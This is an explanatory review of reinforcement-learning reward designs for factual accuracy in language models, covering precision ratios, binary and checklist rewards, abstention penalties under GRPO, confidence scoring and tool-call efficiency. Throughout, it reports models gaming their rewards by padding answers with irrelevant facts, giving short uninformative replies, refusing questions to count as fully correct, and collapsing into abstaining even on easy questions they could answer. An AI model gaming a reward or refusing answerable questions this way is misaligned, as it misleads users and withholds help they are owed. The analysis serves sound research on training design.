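In the ten-question exam, the agent could raise its precision only by skipping questions, but a model writing a biography can also add easy claims. Each supported claim raises a precision below 1, so the model can dilute its errors with facts that are almost certain to be supported, much as hospitals in New York and Pennsylvania improved their mix of patients by adding easy cases.

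The 1 in the denominator may also have helped keep the answers long, just as it led the agent in the exam to answer four questions instead of one. An answer whose claims are all correct scores 0.50 with one claim, 0.91 with ten and 0.98 with fifty. Amatya and colleagues note that the reward therefore favours more claims at the same precision, even when the detail term is switched off.

Suppose a model knows six facts about Wildes, would get four others wrong, and can recite thirty true facts about immigration law.

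| Answer | F/T | F/(T + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One fact about Wildes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Six facts about Wildes | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Six facts and four errors | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| One fact about Wildes, thirty about the law | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Six facts and four errors, thirty facts about the law | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Plain precision gives three of these answers a perfect score. Adding 1 to the denominator breaks the tie in favour of the answer that is mostly about immigration law. It also scores the last answer, which makes four errors about Wildes, slightly above the answer that gives only six facts, all correct.

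A preference term worth 0.1 nearly corrects this. If the judge prefers the six-fact answer to the reference but does not prefer the answer that is mostly about the law to the reference, their scores become 0.96 and 0.97 respectively. With seven facts about Wildes, the relevant answer would have the higher score.

The extra 1 is a possible explanation, but probably only a partial one. It affects the score a lot for very short answers but hardly at all for long ones. At 75% precision, going from 30 claims to 40 raises the score by about 0.006. The 1 could therefore have kept the model from collapsing to a single fact, but it gave only a weak incentive for the longer answers in the table. Every online run in the table used the same first term, so we can't tell from comparing them how much the 1 contributed.

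Others have found that rewarding precision does make answers less detailed. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with rewards based on FActScore, another claim-checking tool. They report that such methods, including online training with GRPO, "consistently sacrifice recall for precision", meaning the answers leave out more relevant facts.

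Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the results of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues with about a tenth of the training. Supported claims per biography fell from 12.0 in the untrained model to 10.3 after fine-tuning and 10.1 after online training, while precision stayed at about 35%. Fine-tuning caused most of the loss of detail, as it did in the original experiment, and online training changed little. Amatya and colleagues acknowledge that these results are almost no evidence of what the full training run would do.

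Their study gives better evidence about irrelevant facts. For every method, about two fifths of the long answers contained at least one supported claim that didn't address the question, so this reward can't be the only cause. But among biographies by the model trained with it, those with more such claims tended to earn a higher reward. When Amatya and colleagues stopped giving credit for irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general questions. These drops are upper bounds, because the program that removed irrelevant claims often removed relevant ones too.

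### All or nothing

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) replaced the ratio with a binary reward. A language model compares the whole answer with retrieved documents and scores it 1 if it finds no contradictions and 0 if it finds any, so adding safe facts to an answer can't make up for an error.

In theory, this reward favours short answers even more strongly than precision does. If each claim has a 97% chance of passing, independently of the others, an answer passes 86% of the time with five claims and 54% of the time with twenty. Every doubtful claim lowers the expected reward, and an answer that only says "I don't know" scores 1.

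A second term in the training objective, the KL penalty, restrains the model by penalising large departures from its original behaviour. In one comparison, when Chen, Asai and colleagues set the strength of this penalty to 0.001, the model exploited the reward by writing very short, uninformative answers, but it didn't do so at 0.003.

With a suitable penalty, the binary reward cut the share of incorrect claims made by Qwen3-8B, another small open model, from 61.9% to 37.5% on two sets of long-answer questions. A continuous VeriScore reward cut it to 40.6%. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, the model's score fell only from 54.7 to 53.9 with the binary reward, but to 42.2 with VeriScore. The VeriScore model had learned to write vaguer text and add irrelevant facts, which fits what Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw.

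The binary reward did shorten answers, but nearly all of the reduction was in incorrect claims, as a designer would hope. Biographies went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

Chen, Asai and colleagues say they stopped training if the score on a general benchmark fell by more than 10%, but the VeriScore model's AlpacaEval score fell by 23%. It isn't clear how they applied the rule to that model, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

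*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found less difference between the two rewards, using a score that combines precision with the number of supported claims. Qwen3-8B scored 65.6 before training, 65.2 after training with the VeriScore reward and 65.8 with the binary reward. On Llama-3.1-8B, both rewards raised the score from 61.5 to about 68. The starting model seems to have mattered more than the reward. But this score gives irrelevant facts full credit, so it would miss much of the damage that AlpacaEval detected.

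Another all-or-nothing reward led the model to make far fewer correct claims. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B without a KL penalty. An answer received 1 if every claim was supported and 0 otherwise, with small deductions for bad formatting and thin content. On LongFact, a set of questions that need several paragraphs to answer, the share of fully correct answers rose from 38.0% to 74.7%, but claims per answer fell from 22.6 to 11.2. About 90% of the original claims had been correct, so the number of correct claims per answer fell from about 20 to 11.

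On biographies, the share of fully correct answers rose from 5% to 44%, but the model had learned to refuse about 30% of the questions, and a refusal counts as fully correct because it makes no claims. The missing KL penalty may explain why this model lost so many true claims while the one trained by Chen, Asai and colleagues lost almost none, but the rewards also differ, since one demands support for every claim and the other only penalises contradictions.

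Wang and colleagues tried two ways to restore the detail. In the first, they rewarded the model when a judge found its answer more informative than the original model's. This barely increased the number of claims. They suspect that the judge preferred the shorter answers because the original model's contained so many errors. In the second, they rewarded the model for making as many claims as the original. It wrote more, but it was the least accurate of the versions they compared.

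### Rewarding what the answer should contain

Counting claims doesn't show a model which facts are missing. In *From Refuse to Richness*, the same group (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with a checklist for each question. Two language models listed the points that a good answer must cover and some optional ones, and a third merged the lists. The required points count for 80% of the coverage score, and optional points count only once the answer covers all the required ones.

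Coverage is also a ratio, but the model can't shrink its denominator because the checklist is finished before the model starts writing. Leaving out a required point lowers the score, and adding a fact about immigration law doesn't raise it unless that fact is on the checklist.

Qwen3-4B was trained with several rewards. In the table, "support" is an all-or-nothing score for having no unsupported sentences, and "preference" is a small bonus for beating the original model's answer.

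| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage score | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Support, number of supported claims, preference | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Support, coverage, preference | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

Rewarding support alone doubled the share of fully supported answers but reduced coverage. Rewarding coverage alone increased coverage but reduced the share of fully supported answers, because the reward didn't penalize false statements the model added as it worked through the list. The third reward adapts the one from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, replacing F/(T + 1) with the all-or-nothing score. It increased the number of claims, but coverage stayed below the untrained model's.

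Only the combination in the last row improved both measures, and it did so on a second model too. Training that model on support alone had sharply shortened its answers within a few steps, so Wang and colleagues gave a fixed penalty to any answer too short to judge.

The gain in coverage is partly built in, because training and testing use the same kind of checklist. The results on other tasks are more independent. On creative-writing prompts, Qwen3-4B's win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 20.8% to 29.2% with the combined reward and fell to 10.8% when only support was rewarded. The combined reward still requires someone to decide how much a missing point matters compared with an unsupported sentence.

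Li and colleagues build their checklist from eight answers sampled from the original model, keeping the claims that Wikipedia supports and dropping duplicates and unimportant items. During training, the model is rewarded for covering the list, while a second model scores the truthfulness of its claims. The researchers report a better balance between precision and completeness than with precision-based rewards. The checklist can't include facts that the original model never produced, which limits how much it encourages guessing but also how complete it can be.

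Luo and colleagues score each step of the model's reasoning rather than the whole answer. They use VeriScore to measure the share of claims in a step that are supported, and label the step reliable if that share is above a fixed cutoff. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer to remove or tone down anything that rests on unreliable steps, and the model learns to produce both the labels and the revised answer. Like c in a difference objective, the cutoff doesn't depend on how accurate the rest of the answer is. This method scored higher than both the VeriScore and binary rewards on all four models in their comparison, with a score of 69.1 on Qwen3-8B.

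## Accuracy on attempted questions and the option to abstain

A short factual question usually has one correct answer, so a model can't pad its reply with safe facts as it can in a biography. It can still decline to answer, and how often it should decline depends on the score for "I don't know".

### Scoring "I don't know"

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduces SimpleQA, a set of short questions with reference answers. A grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply is "not attempted" if it neither fully gives the reference answer nor contradicts it. Accuracy can then mean correct replies divided by all questions or by attempted questions only. The paper calls the second ratio "correct given attempted", which is the same as precision.

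Suppose three models take the same 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 100 | 50 | 5 |
| Correct | 60 | 45 | 5 |
| Accuracy over all questions | 60% | 45% | 5% |
| Accuracy over attempted questions | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| F-score | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Points if each error costs 1 | 20 | 40 | 5 |
| Points if each error costs 9 | −300 | 0 | 5 |

Accuracy over all questions has a fixed denominator, so a model can't raise it by skipping questions. But a wrong answer and an abstention both count as zero, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Accuracy over attempted questions instead rewards skipping hard questions, so it favours model C, which answered almost nothing.

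SimpleQA's F-score compromises between the two accuracies by taking their harmonic mean. With C correct answers, A attempts and Q questions, it simplifies to 2C/(A + Q), which is still a ratio. An attempt with probability p of success adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so by the marginal rule it raises the score if p is greater than half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 0.60 should therefore attempt any question it has more than a 30% chance of getting right, while a model with 0.20 should attempt any above 10%, and it seems odd to reward the weaker model for guessing more freely.

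The SimpleQA paper notes that a score with a fixed penalty for errors doesn't have this loophole. With a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, a model must get more than 90% of its attempts right to score above zero, and none of the models tested in 2024 did. A later benchmark, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), still uses accuracy over all questions as its main measure for short questions, though it acknowledges that guessing is the best strategy under this measure.

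### The threshold for answering

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that grading that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else helps explain why language models state falsehoods confidently. When asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates. Under this grading, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes, so a model that always guesses will outrank an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

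To see how a penalty changes this, suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −w and abstaining earns a. A model with probability p of being right expects p − (1 − p)w from answering. It should answer if

p − (1 − p)w > a.

Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + w) > a + w, or

p > (a + w)/(1 + w).

If abstaining scores the same as an error (a = −w), the threshold is zero, and if it scores the same as a right answer (a = 1), the model should never answer.

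Kalai and colleagues set a = 0 and w = t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence they want the model to have before it answers. Then 1 + w = 1/(1 − t), so the threshold is w/(1 + w) = t. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9. For 75% the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2. The total score is C − w(A − C), which equals (1 + w)(C − tA). Apart from the constant factor 1 + w, this is a difference objective that adds 1 for each correct answer and subtracts t for each attempt.

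They also want the test to state the threshold t in its instructions. Otherwise, a cautious model does well under some penalties and a bold one under others, so their ranking depends on a number the models weren't given. If t is stated, one model can adapt to every threshold. The choice of t is still somewhat arbitrary, since the harm from a wrong answer depends on who is asking and why, but stating it lets everyone see what was chosen.

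### Training with three rewards

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty of this kind in training. The reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%. The paper compares this with a two-valued reward that gives −1 for both errors and abstentions. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, trained with GRPO and tested with retrieved documents on CRAG, a set of factual questions.

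| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

The two-valued reward almost eliminated abstention, as Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts. The three-valued reward reduced correct answers by about four percentage points and halved the errors. On questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-valued reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the two-valued reward was wrong nearly every time.

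Wei and colleagues also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5, which put the threshold at 25% and 75%. The model abstained on 15.4% of questions with the lower reward and 33.7% with the higher one, so it abstained more when the threshold was higher, as it should. They conclude that a reward of 0 is best, but they compare the rewards by right answers minus wrong ones, which is the score that a reward of 0 trains for.

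It is fairer to judge each model by the reward it was trained on. When abstaining earns −0.5, the model trained with that reward scores 23.1, but the model trained with a reward of 0 for abstaining scores 25.2. So training with the −0.5 reward didn't find the best available policy for that reward. This gap is small, but gaps in other experiments were much larger.

### Models that abstain on everything

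In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Llama model with the same three rewards on Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. With a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on every question and stopped learning. They call this the "abstention trap". With larger batches, the model did not abstain on every question, but its accuracy still fell early in training.

An agent that maximises precision also says very little, but that is because near-silence is the best policy under precision. The designer has to change the score. Under Gao and colleagues' three rewards, total silence earns 0. This was better than the model's score before training, when it got 38.7% of questions right and 55.3% wrong, or −16.6 points per 100 questions. But with the training method they later developed, the same model got 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong, or +26.0 points. Ordinary training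 never reached that policy, even though the policy scores much higher than silence.

The same thing happened to a search agent, a model that looks things up before it answers. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for refusing. With a refusal reward of 0.05, the agent should refuse a question only if it has less than a 5% chance of getting it right, but it refused 99.9% of the questions. With a refusal reward of 0, it refused 1.7% and got 49.3% right.

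The agent's initial lack of skill probably contributed to this. The threshold applies to the agent's current chance of success, and an agent that hasn't yet learned to search may be below 5% on many questions. Refusing is then the better choice, but an agent that always refuses never gets the practice that would make answering worthwhile. When Zhang, Fan and colleagues first trained the model on 5,000 examples of successful searching, it refused only 23.9% of the time with a refusal reward of 0.2.

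*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied the abstention reward from −1 to 0 on three sets of questions, with errors fixed at −1. At −1 the model answered almost everything. At −0.9, where the threshold for answering is only 5%, coverage dropped abruptly. Raising the reward further had little effect and sometimes increased coverage instead of reducing it. In the main experiments with three models, changing the reward from −0.5 to 0.5 should have moved the threshold from 25% to 75%, but coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine cases.

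### Why a tiny reward acts like a large one

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can explain much of the jump between −1 and −0.9. Suppose the model replies to a hard question five times, giving four wrong answers and one abstention.

| Reward for abstaining | Group average | Standard deviation | Advantage of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.9 | −0.98 | 0.04 | 2 |
| 0 | −0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |

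In a group containing only errors and abstentions, it matters whether abstaining earns a higher reward than an error, but after the division the size of the difference has no effect. Gao and colleagues found that these groups were the most common of those that affect how often the model abstains. They therefore dominate early training and push the model strongly towards abstaining, even if the designer intended only a slight incentive.

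Groups that contain a right answer push the other way, but more weakly. With one right answer, three wrong ones and an abstention worth −0.9, the advantage of abstaining is about −0.4. Averaging over all the possible groups of five with one abstention, GRPO encourages abstaining whenever the chance of a right answer is below about 30%, although the reward sets the threshold at 5%. (Zhang, Wang and colleagues used groups of five.)

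*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same distortion appears at the other extreme, when the model almost always abstains. A group then contains at most one real answer. Regardless of the penalty for errors, that answer's advantage is √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, where G is the group size. The model therefore learns to answer when it is right more than half the time. A penalty of 9, intended to set the threshold at 90%, sets it at 50% instead.

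### Why learning stops

A group of replies that all earn the same reward gives GRPO no learning signal, because none of them is above or below the group's average. Once the model abstains on every question, all the replies in each group earn the same reward, so the model barely changes and keeps abstaining however long GRPO training continues.

Lowering the abstention reward at this point has no effect, because it lowers the average reward by the same amount. A model that still answers once in a thousand attempts has a slim chance of recovering, because fewer than 1% of its groups of eight attempts contain an answer to learn from.

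Che and colleagues prove that the KL penalty, which discourages large departures from the original model, often doesn't prevent this collapse. Suppose that a single internal number determines P, the probability that the model answers. The effects of the reward and the KL penalty on that number are both proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 attempts. As the model answers more rarely, the penalty's effect, which should reverse the collapse, therefore shrinks along with the effect of the reward that drives it.

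They identify three conditions for this kind of collapse: answering every question loses points on average, the model uses a shared and limited internal signal to decide whether to answer different questions, and abstaining is an action it chooses during training. The shared signal matters because what the model learns from hard questions also affects whether it answers easy ones. If the model could learn about each question separately, it would abstain only on the hard ones.

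To test this, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions, restricting the model's first token to either "answer" or "refuse". Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering 500 easy questions held out from training fell from 1.000 to below 0.01. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% of these questions right. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that penalties on the hard questions made the model refuse easy questions it could answer.

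The update in these runs did not divide by the standard deviation, so that division can't be the only cause of collapse. In a single run, a larger 7B model also collapsed within ten steps, then abstained almost always for about 6,000 steps before recovering. Few designers would wait that long for a recovery, and they might not notice the collapse, because average reward rises towards zero as the model abstains more, which looks like progress on the training curve.

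### When three rewards work

Che and colleagues offer some reasons why Wei and colleagues' model did not collapse. Its penalty was already 1, so the shift to an effective penalty of 1 changed nothing. The model also had retrieved documents, so answering every question may have earned points on average, and the first condition for collapse would then not be met.

This doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Wei and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B without retrieval. The version trained to answer everything got 35.3% of CRAG questions right and 64.5% wrong, so answering everything lost points. Yet the model trained with three rewards still answered about a third of the questions, getting 24.9% of all questions right and 8.7% wrong. Che and colleagues' conditions are necessary for collapse but may not be sufficient, and the group hasn't tested models that can phrase refusals freely.

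Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found both outcomes in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. They trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions from MedMCQA, with rewards of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining. Qwen-3-4B's abstention rate rose gradually, from 0% to 6.5%, 16% and 41%, as the reward for abstaining rose from −0.5 to 0.3. Granite-3.3-2B abstained on 7% of questions when that reward was −0.25, 78% when it was 0 and 100% when it was 0.3.

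The next table compares the threshold implied by the rewards with how often each model abstained. The questions differ between studies, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Model | Lower threshold | Abstained | Higher threshold | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search agent from scratch (Zhang, Fan and colleagues) | 0% | 1.7% | 5% | 99.9% |
| Search agent after examples (Zhang, Fan and colleagues) | 20% | 23.9% | 80% | 44.1% |
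| Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) | 25% | 48% | 75% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Wei and colleagues) | 25% | 15.4% | 75% | 33.7% |
| Qwen-3-4B (Jha and colleagues) | 25% | 0% | 65% | 41% |
| Granite-3.3-2B (Jha and colleagues) | 25% | 0% | 65% | 100% |

The zero abstention rates at the 25% threshold are sensible, since the questions have four options and a random guess is right a quarter of the time. Granite's total abstention at 65% may also be close to the best it could do. It got 46.8% of questions right before training, so if it could select questions to answer no better than at random, it should have abstained on all of them. The version trained with an abstention reward of 0 selected somewhat better than that, getting 15 right of the 21 questions it answered per 100. Under a reward of 0.3, that version would earn 32.4 points per 100 questions, compared with 30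 for abstaining on all of them. With only about 100 test questions, this difference is too small to show which is better.

Training can also get stuck at the opposite extreme, where the model never abstains. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time before training and never after training with an abstention reward of −0.25. A model can't learn that abstaining can bring a higher reward if it never abstains during training. Jha and colleagues got Granite to abstain by first training it on examples whose target answer was "I don't know", but this also lowered the number of right answers.

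### Rewards that depend on difficulty

Some fixes make the reward for abstaining depend on how hard the question is for the model. Gao and colleagues estimate this difficulty from the replies in each GRPO group. If at least one reply is right, they treat the question as answerable and give abstentions −1; otherwise, abstentions get 1. Wrong answers always get −1.

The new reward changes the best policy as well as the training. If the seven other replies in a group of eight are all attempts, abstaining earns 1 if all seven are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)⁷, and −1 otherwise. Answering then has the higher expected reward if p > (1 − p)⁷, which means p above about 20%, compared with 50% under the fixed rewards. But if every reply is an abstention, each earns 1 and the advantages are again zero, so training can still get stuck at always abstaining.

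To prevent this, Gao and colleagues train in two stages. The first uses a simpler reward on half the questions, 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so groups containing only errors and abstentions produce no update on those questions. The second uses the difficulty-based reward on every question. When the first stage used the simple reward on all questions, the model stopped abstaining altogether, and the second stage could not restore abstention.

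Across two models and four tests, their method beat the fixed rewards in seven of eight cases on right answers minus wrong ones, the score that the fixed rewards were supposed to maximise. This is good evidence that the fixed rewards had been failing as a training signal. Wei and colleagues had tried a similar idea, but their score fell from 37.2 to 32.7. They had decided before training which questions were beyond the model, and they suspect that those labels went out of date as the model improved.

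Zhang, Fan and colleagues estimate p for each question from an earlier model that always answers, then set the refusal reward to 1 − p^γ. The "courage" factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and lower values encourage answering. They also lower the reward when the model refuses more of a batch than expected and raise it when the model refuses less.

If we ignore the batch correction, an ideal agent would answer when p > 1 − p^γ. With γ = 0.2 the threshold is about 25%, so a fixed refusal reward of 0.25 would give an ideal agent the same policy. Any benefit must come from making that policy easier to learn. With γ = 0.2 and the initial examples, the agent got 52.9% of all questions right and 66.2% of those it attempted, compared with 48.8% and 64.9% for a fixed reward of 0.2. Without the examples, it refused 24.6% of questions instead of nearly all of them. But the batch correction has to act early,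 because rewards still cancel out when every reply in a group gets the same one.

### Reweighting the update

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the three rewards unchanged and adjusts the advantages. It adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of attempts in the group that were right. This raises the advantage of abstaining when most attempts fail and lowers it when most succeed.

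They do this after GRPO has calculated the advantages, because all replies in a group share the same average reward and standard deviation. Raising the abstention reward on a hard question raises the average, which weakens the signal from a rare right answer. When they changed the reward directly, accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

The formula from Pan and colleagues implies a 50% threshold, the same one they say the fixed reward imposes regardless of difficulty. Abstaining is worth 1 − 2p and answering is worth 2p − 1, which are equal at p = 0.5. Like the courage factor, their formula changes how the model learns but not the ideal policy. It could make the abstention trap worse, because in a group with only errors and abstentions, p̂ is zero and each abstention gets an extra push of 1.

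The reported gains are modest. In a single training run of 20 steps, the method beat the fixed rewards on 17 of 31 sets of questions, with almost the same accuracy. A weaker version of the adjustment caused both abstention quality and accuracy to collapse, which suggests the results are fragile.

### Training confidence instead of silence

Che and colleagues' own repair is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is

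α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, and a model maximises its expected reward by reporting its true chance of being right. After training, the designer picks a threshold and withholds any answer with lower confidence.

The bonus α for a right answer has to be greater than 1. Without the bonus, a model with a 30% chance of being right expects a reward of 0.79 if it reports its confidence honestly, but it could earn 1 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had earlier combined a reward for correctness with a Brier score and found that accuracy and calibration improved together.

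On the mixture of questions that had led the 1.5B model to abstain, training with α = 2 raised coverage from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7B model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. Che and colleagues took the confidence from a small classifier that reads the model's internal state, and they have not tested whether the method works when the model writes its confidence in words.

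Zhang, Wang and colleagues first train the model only to answer correctly, then use a separate confidence estimate to decide which answers to withhold. Adjusting the confidence threshold changes coverage without retraining, so the same model can be used in a hospital that needs caution and in a casual quiz app.

They compare methods at the same coverage, because error rates mean little otherwise. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% right isn't necessarily better at abstaining than one that answers 80% and gets 90% right, since the second might also reach 99% on its most confident 5%. At equal coverage, their method with a classifier as the confidence estimate had an average error rate 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The whole advantage came from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. On the other two models, TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points.

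They also found that TruthRL outperformed filtering the original model's answers because it gave better answers, though it was no better at choosing which to withhold. About 84% of the questions it abstained on were ones the original model would have got wrong, compared with about 85% for a filter using a good confidence estimate. Learning to abstain during training may therefore add little that a filter couldn't provide. However, the model has to produce each answer before the filter can reject it, and training for accuracy sometimes makes the model's own confidence signals less reliable. Refitting the classifier after training largely fixed the second problem.

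### Stopping partway through

A model that reasons at length before answering can save much of that computation by giving up early. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) train a small classifier to estimate, at each token, the chance that the final answer will be right. If the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and r for abstaining, the model stops as soon as the estimate falls below r. An agent that quits failing tasks to protect its success rate uses similar information, but here each abstention still counts toward the score, with a value of r.

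They prove that with perfect estimates this rule never does worse than always finishing. It can still do worse than waiting. Suppose r is 0.3 and the model has a 20% chance of success, but the next few lines will show whether its approach works. Stopping now earns 0.3. Continuing, and stopping only if the approach fails, earns 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. The rule stops now because it compares r with the chance of success if the model always finishes. Davidov and colleagues show that the rule beats a decision at a fixed later point if reasoning that looks hopeless never recovers before that point.

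On OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, the small model Phi-3 got 16% right when it answered everything. When it abstained on 90% of the problems, it got 64% of the rest right with this rule, compared with 34% with the baseline methods. The rule was much better at choosing which problems to finish, but with so many abstentions the model solved about 6% of all the problems instead of 16%. Whether abstaining this often is worthwhile depends on r, which should reflect what happens to the skipped problems, such as whether a person or a stronger model takes them over.

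## Correct answers per tool call

A language model agent can call tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Each call takes time and often costs money, but training that rewards only correct answers does not discourage unnecessary calls. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a second model to review 221 runs on GAIA, a set of multi-step tasks for AI assistants. By that model's assessment, the agents could have left out 68% of their calls without losing the evidence for their answers.

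*Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) measures this waste with tool productivity, the number of correct answers divided by the number of tool calls over a whole test. The agent decides how often to call a tool, so it controls the denominator.

### Dividing by zero calls

Tool productivity is undefined for a model that never calls a tool, because it divides correct answers by the number of calls. Such a model can still get many answers right, whereas a model that attempts nothing, the corresponding case for precision, gets none right. Qwen2.5-3B, trained to answer without searching, got 22.6% of Natural Questions right, or 226 correct answers with zero calls over 1,000 questions. Wang and colleagues leave its tool productivity blank.

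If that model made one pointless search, its 226 correct answers would give it a productivity of 226, compared with 0.44 for the best 3B model in the paper, which got 444 questions right with 1,008 searches. An agent that maximised tool productivity would therefore make one search and stop, because a second would have to add more than 226 correct answers to raise the ratio.

*Learning When to Use Tools*, a Stanford student project by Srinivasan, uses the accuracy gained over using no tools as the numerator. This is more sensible because it gives no credit for answers the model would have got right anyway, but the marginal rule still applies. In the project's toy environment, an agent without tools succeeds on 90% of easy tasks, 50% of medium ones and 10% of hard ones, and the right tool raises each figure to about 100%. The gain per call is highest, at 0.9, if the agent uses tools only on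 hard tasks. If each call counts as a loss of 0.1 correct answers, that agent misses a net gain of 0.4 on every medium task.

### The OTC reward

Wang and colleagues do not train on tool productivity itself. Their method, OTC, gives a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0, then multiplies this by a factor that falls as the model makes more calls. In the version for PPO, the factor after m searches is

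cos(mπ/(2m + 4)),

where 4 is the most searches the model may make.

| Searches | Factor | Cost of the last search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | – |
| 1 | 0.866 | 0.134 |
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.159 |
| 3 | 0.588 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.088 |

A correct answer scores at least 0.5 and a wrong one scores 0, so the model can't get a very large score by avoiding tools.

The model can still earn more reward by giving up some correct answers. A first search increases its expected reward only if the chance of success with the search, multiplied by 0.866, exceeds the chance without it. If the model has an 80% chance unaided, the search has to raise that above 92%, so the model earns more by skipping a search that would raise it to 90%. Wang and colleagues argue theoretically that their reward preserves accuracy, but in their argument the best policy answers every question correctly, which none of their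 models came close to doing.

The version for GRPO is more lenient. It tracks n, the fewest calls in any correct answer to the same question so far. If n is at least 1, the factor is sin(mπ/(m + n)), which equals 1 when m = n. If the model has never answered a question correctly without searching, its first search therefore doesn't lower the reward. But n can only fall, so one lucky guess without a search sets it to zero permanently, and every later search on that question lowers the reward.

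### What the saved searches cost

The search experiments use Search-R1 as the baseline, which rewards correct answers regardless of the number of searches. The table shows results per 1,000 questions on Natural Questions.

| Model and algorithm | Baseline: right | Searches | Productivity | OTC: right | Searches | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 403 | 1,738 | 0.232 | 355 | 1,010 | 0.351 |
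| 3B, GRPO | 404 | 1,426 | 0.283 | 444 | 1,008 | 0.440 |
| 7B, PPO | 449 | 3,282 | 0.136 | 446 | 1,040 | 0.429 |
| 7B, GRPO | 399 | 1,697 | 0.235 | 444 | 990 | 0.448 |

In the first row, productivity rises by 51%, but the model gives 48 fewer correct answers and makes 728 fewer searches than the baseline. The baseline is therefore better whenever a correct answer is worth more than the cost of 728/48, or about 15.2, searches. If a search costs a tenth of a cent, that threshold is about 1.5 cents.

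That OTC model also did barely better than a much simpler system that always searches once before answering, which got 348 questions right with 1,000 searches. If the numerator counts only correct answers beyond the 226 that a model gets without searching, OTC's lead over the baseline shrinks from 51% to about 25%.

The other three rows are much better for OTC. The 7B model trained with PPO got three fewer questions right but made 2,242 fewer searches, which is a good trade unless each search counts for almost nothing. Both GRPO models got more questions right with fewer searches, so they beat their baselines however much a search counts against them. On five other sets of questions, the 7B PPO model also beat its baseline every time, while the 3B PPO model did worse on four and tied on the fifth. The abstract of the NeurIPS version, *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model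 to Act Efficiently*, now says that accuracy is comparable "especially for the larger models".

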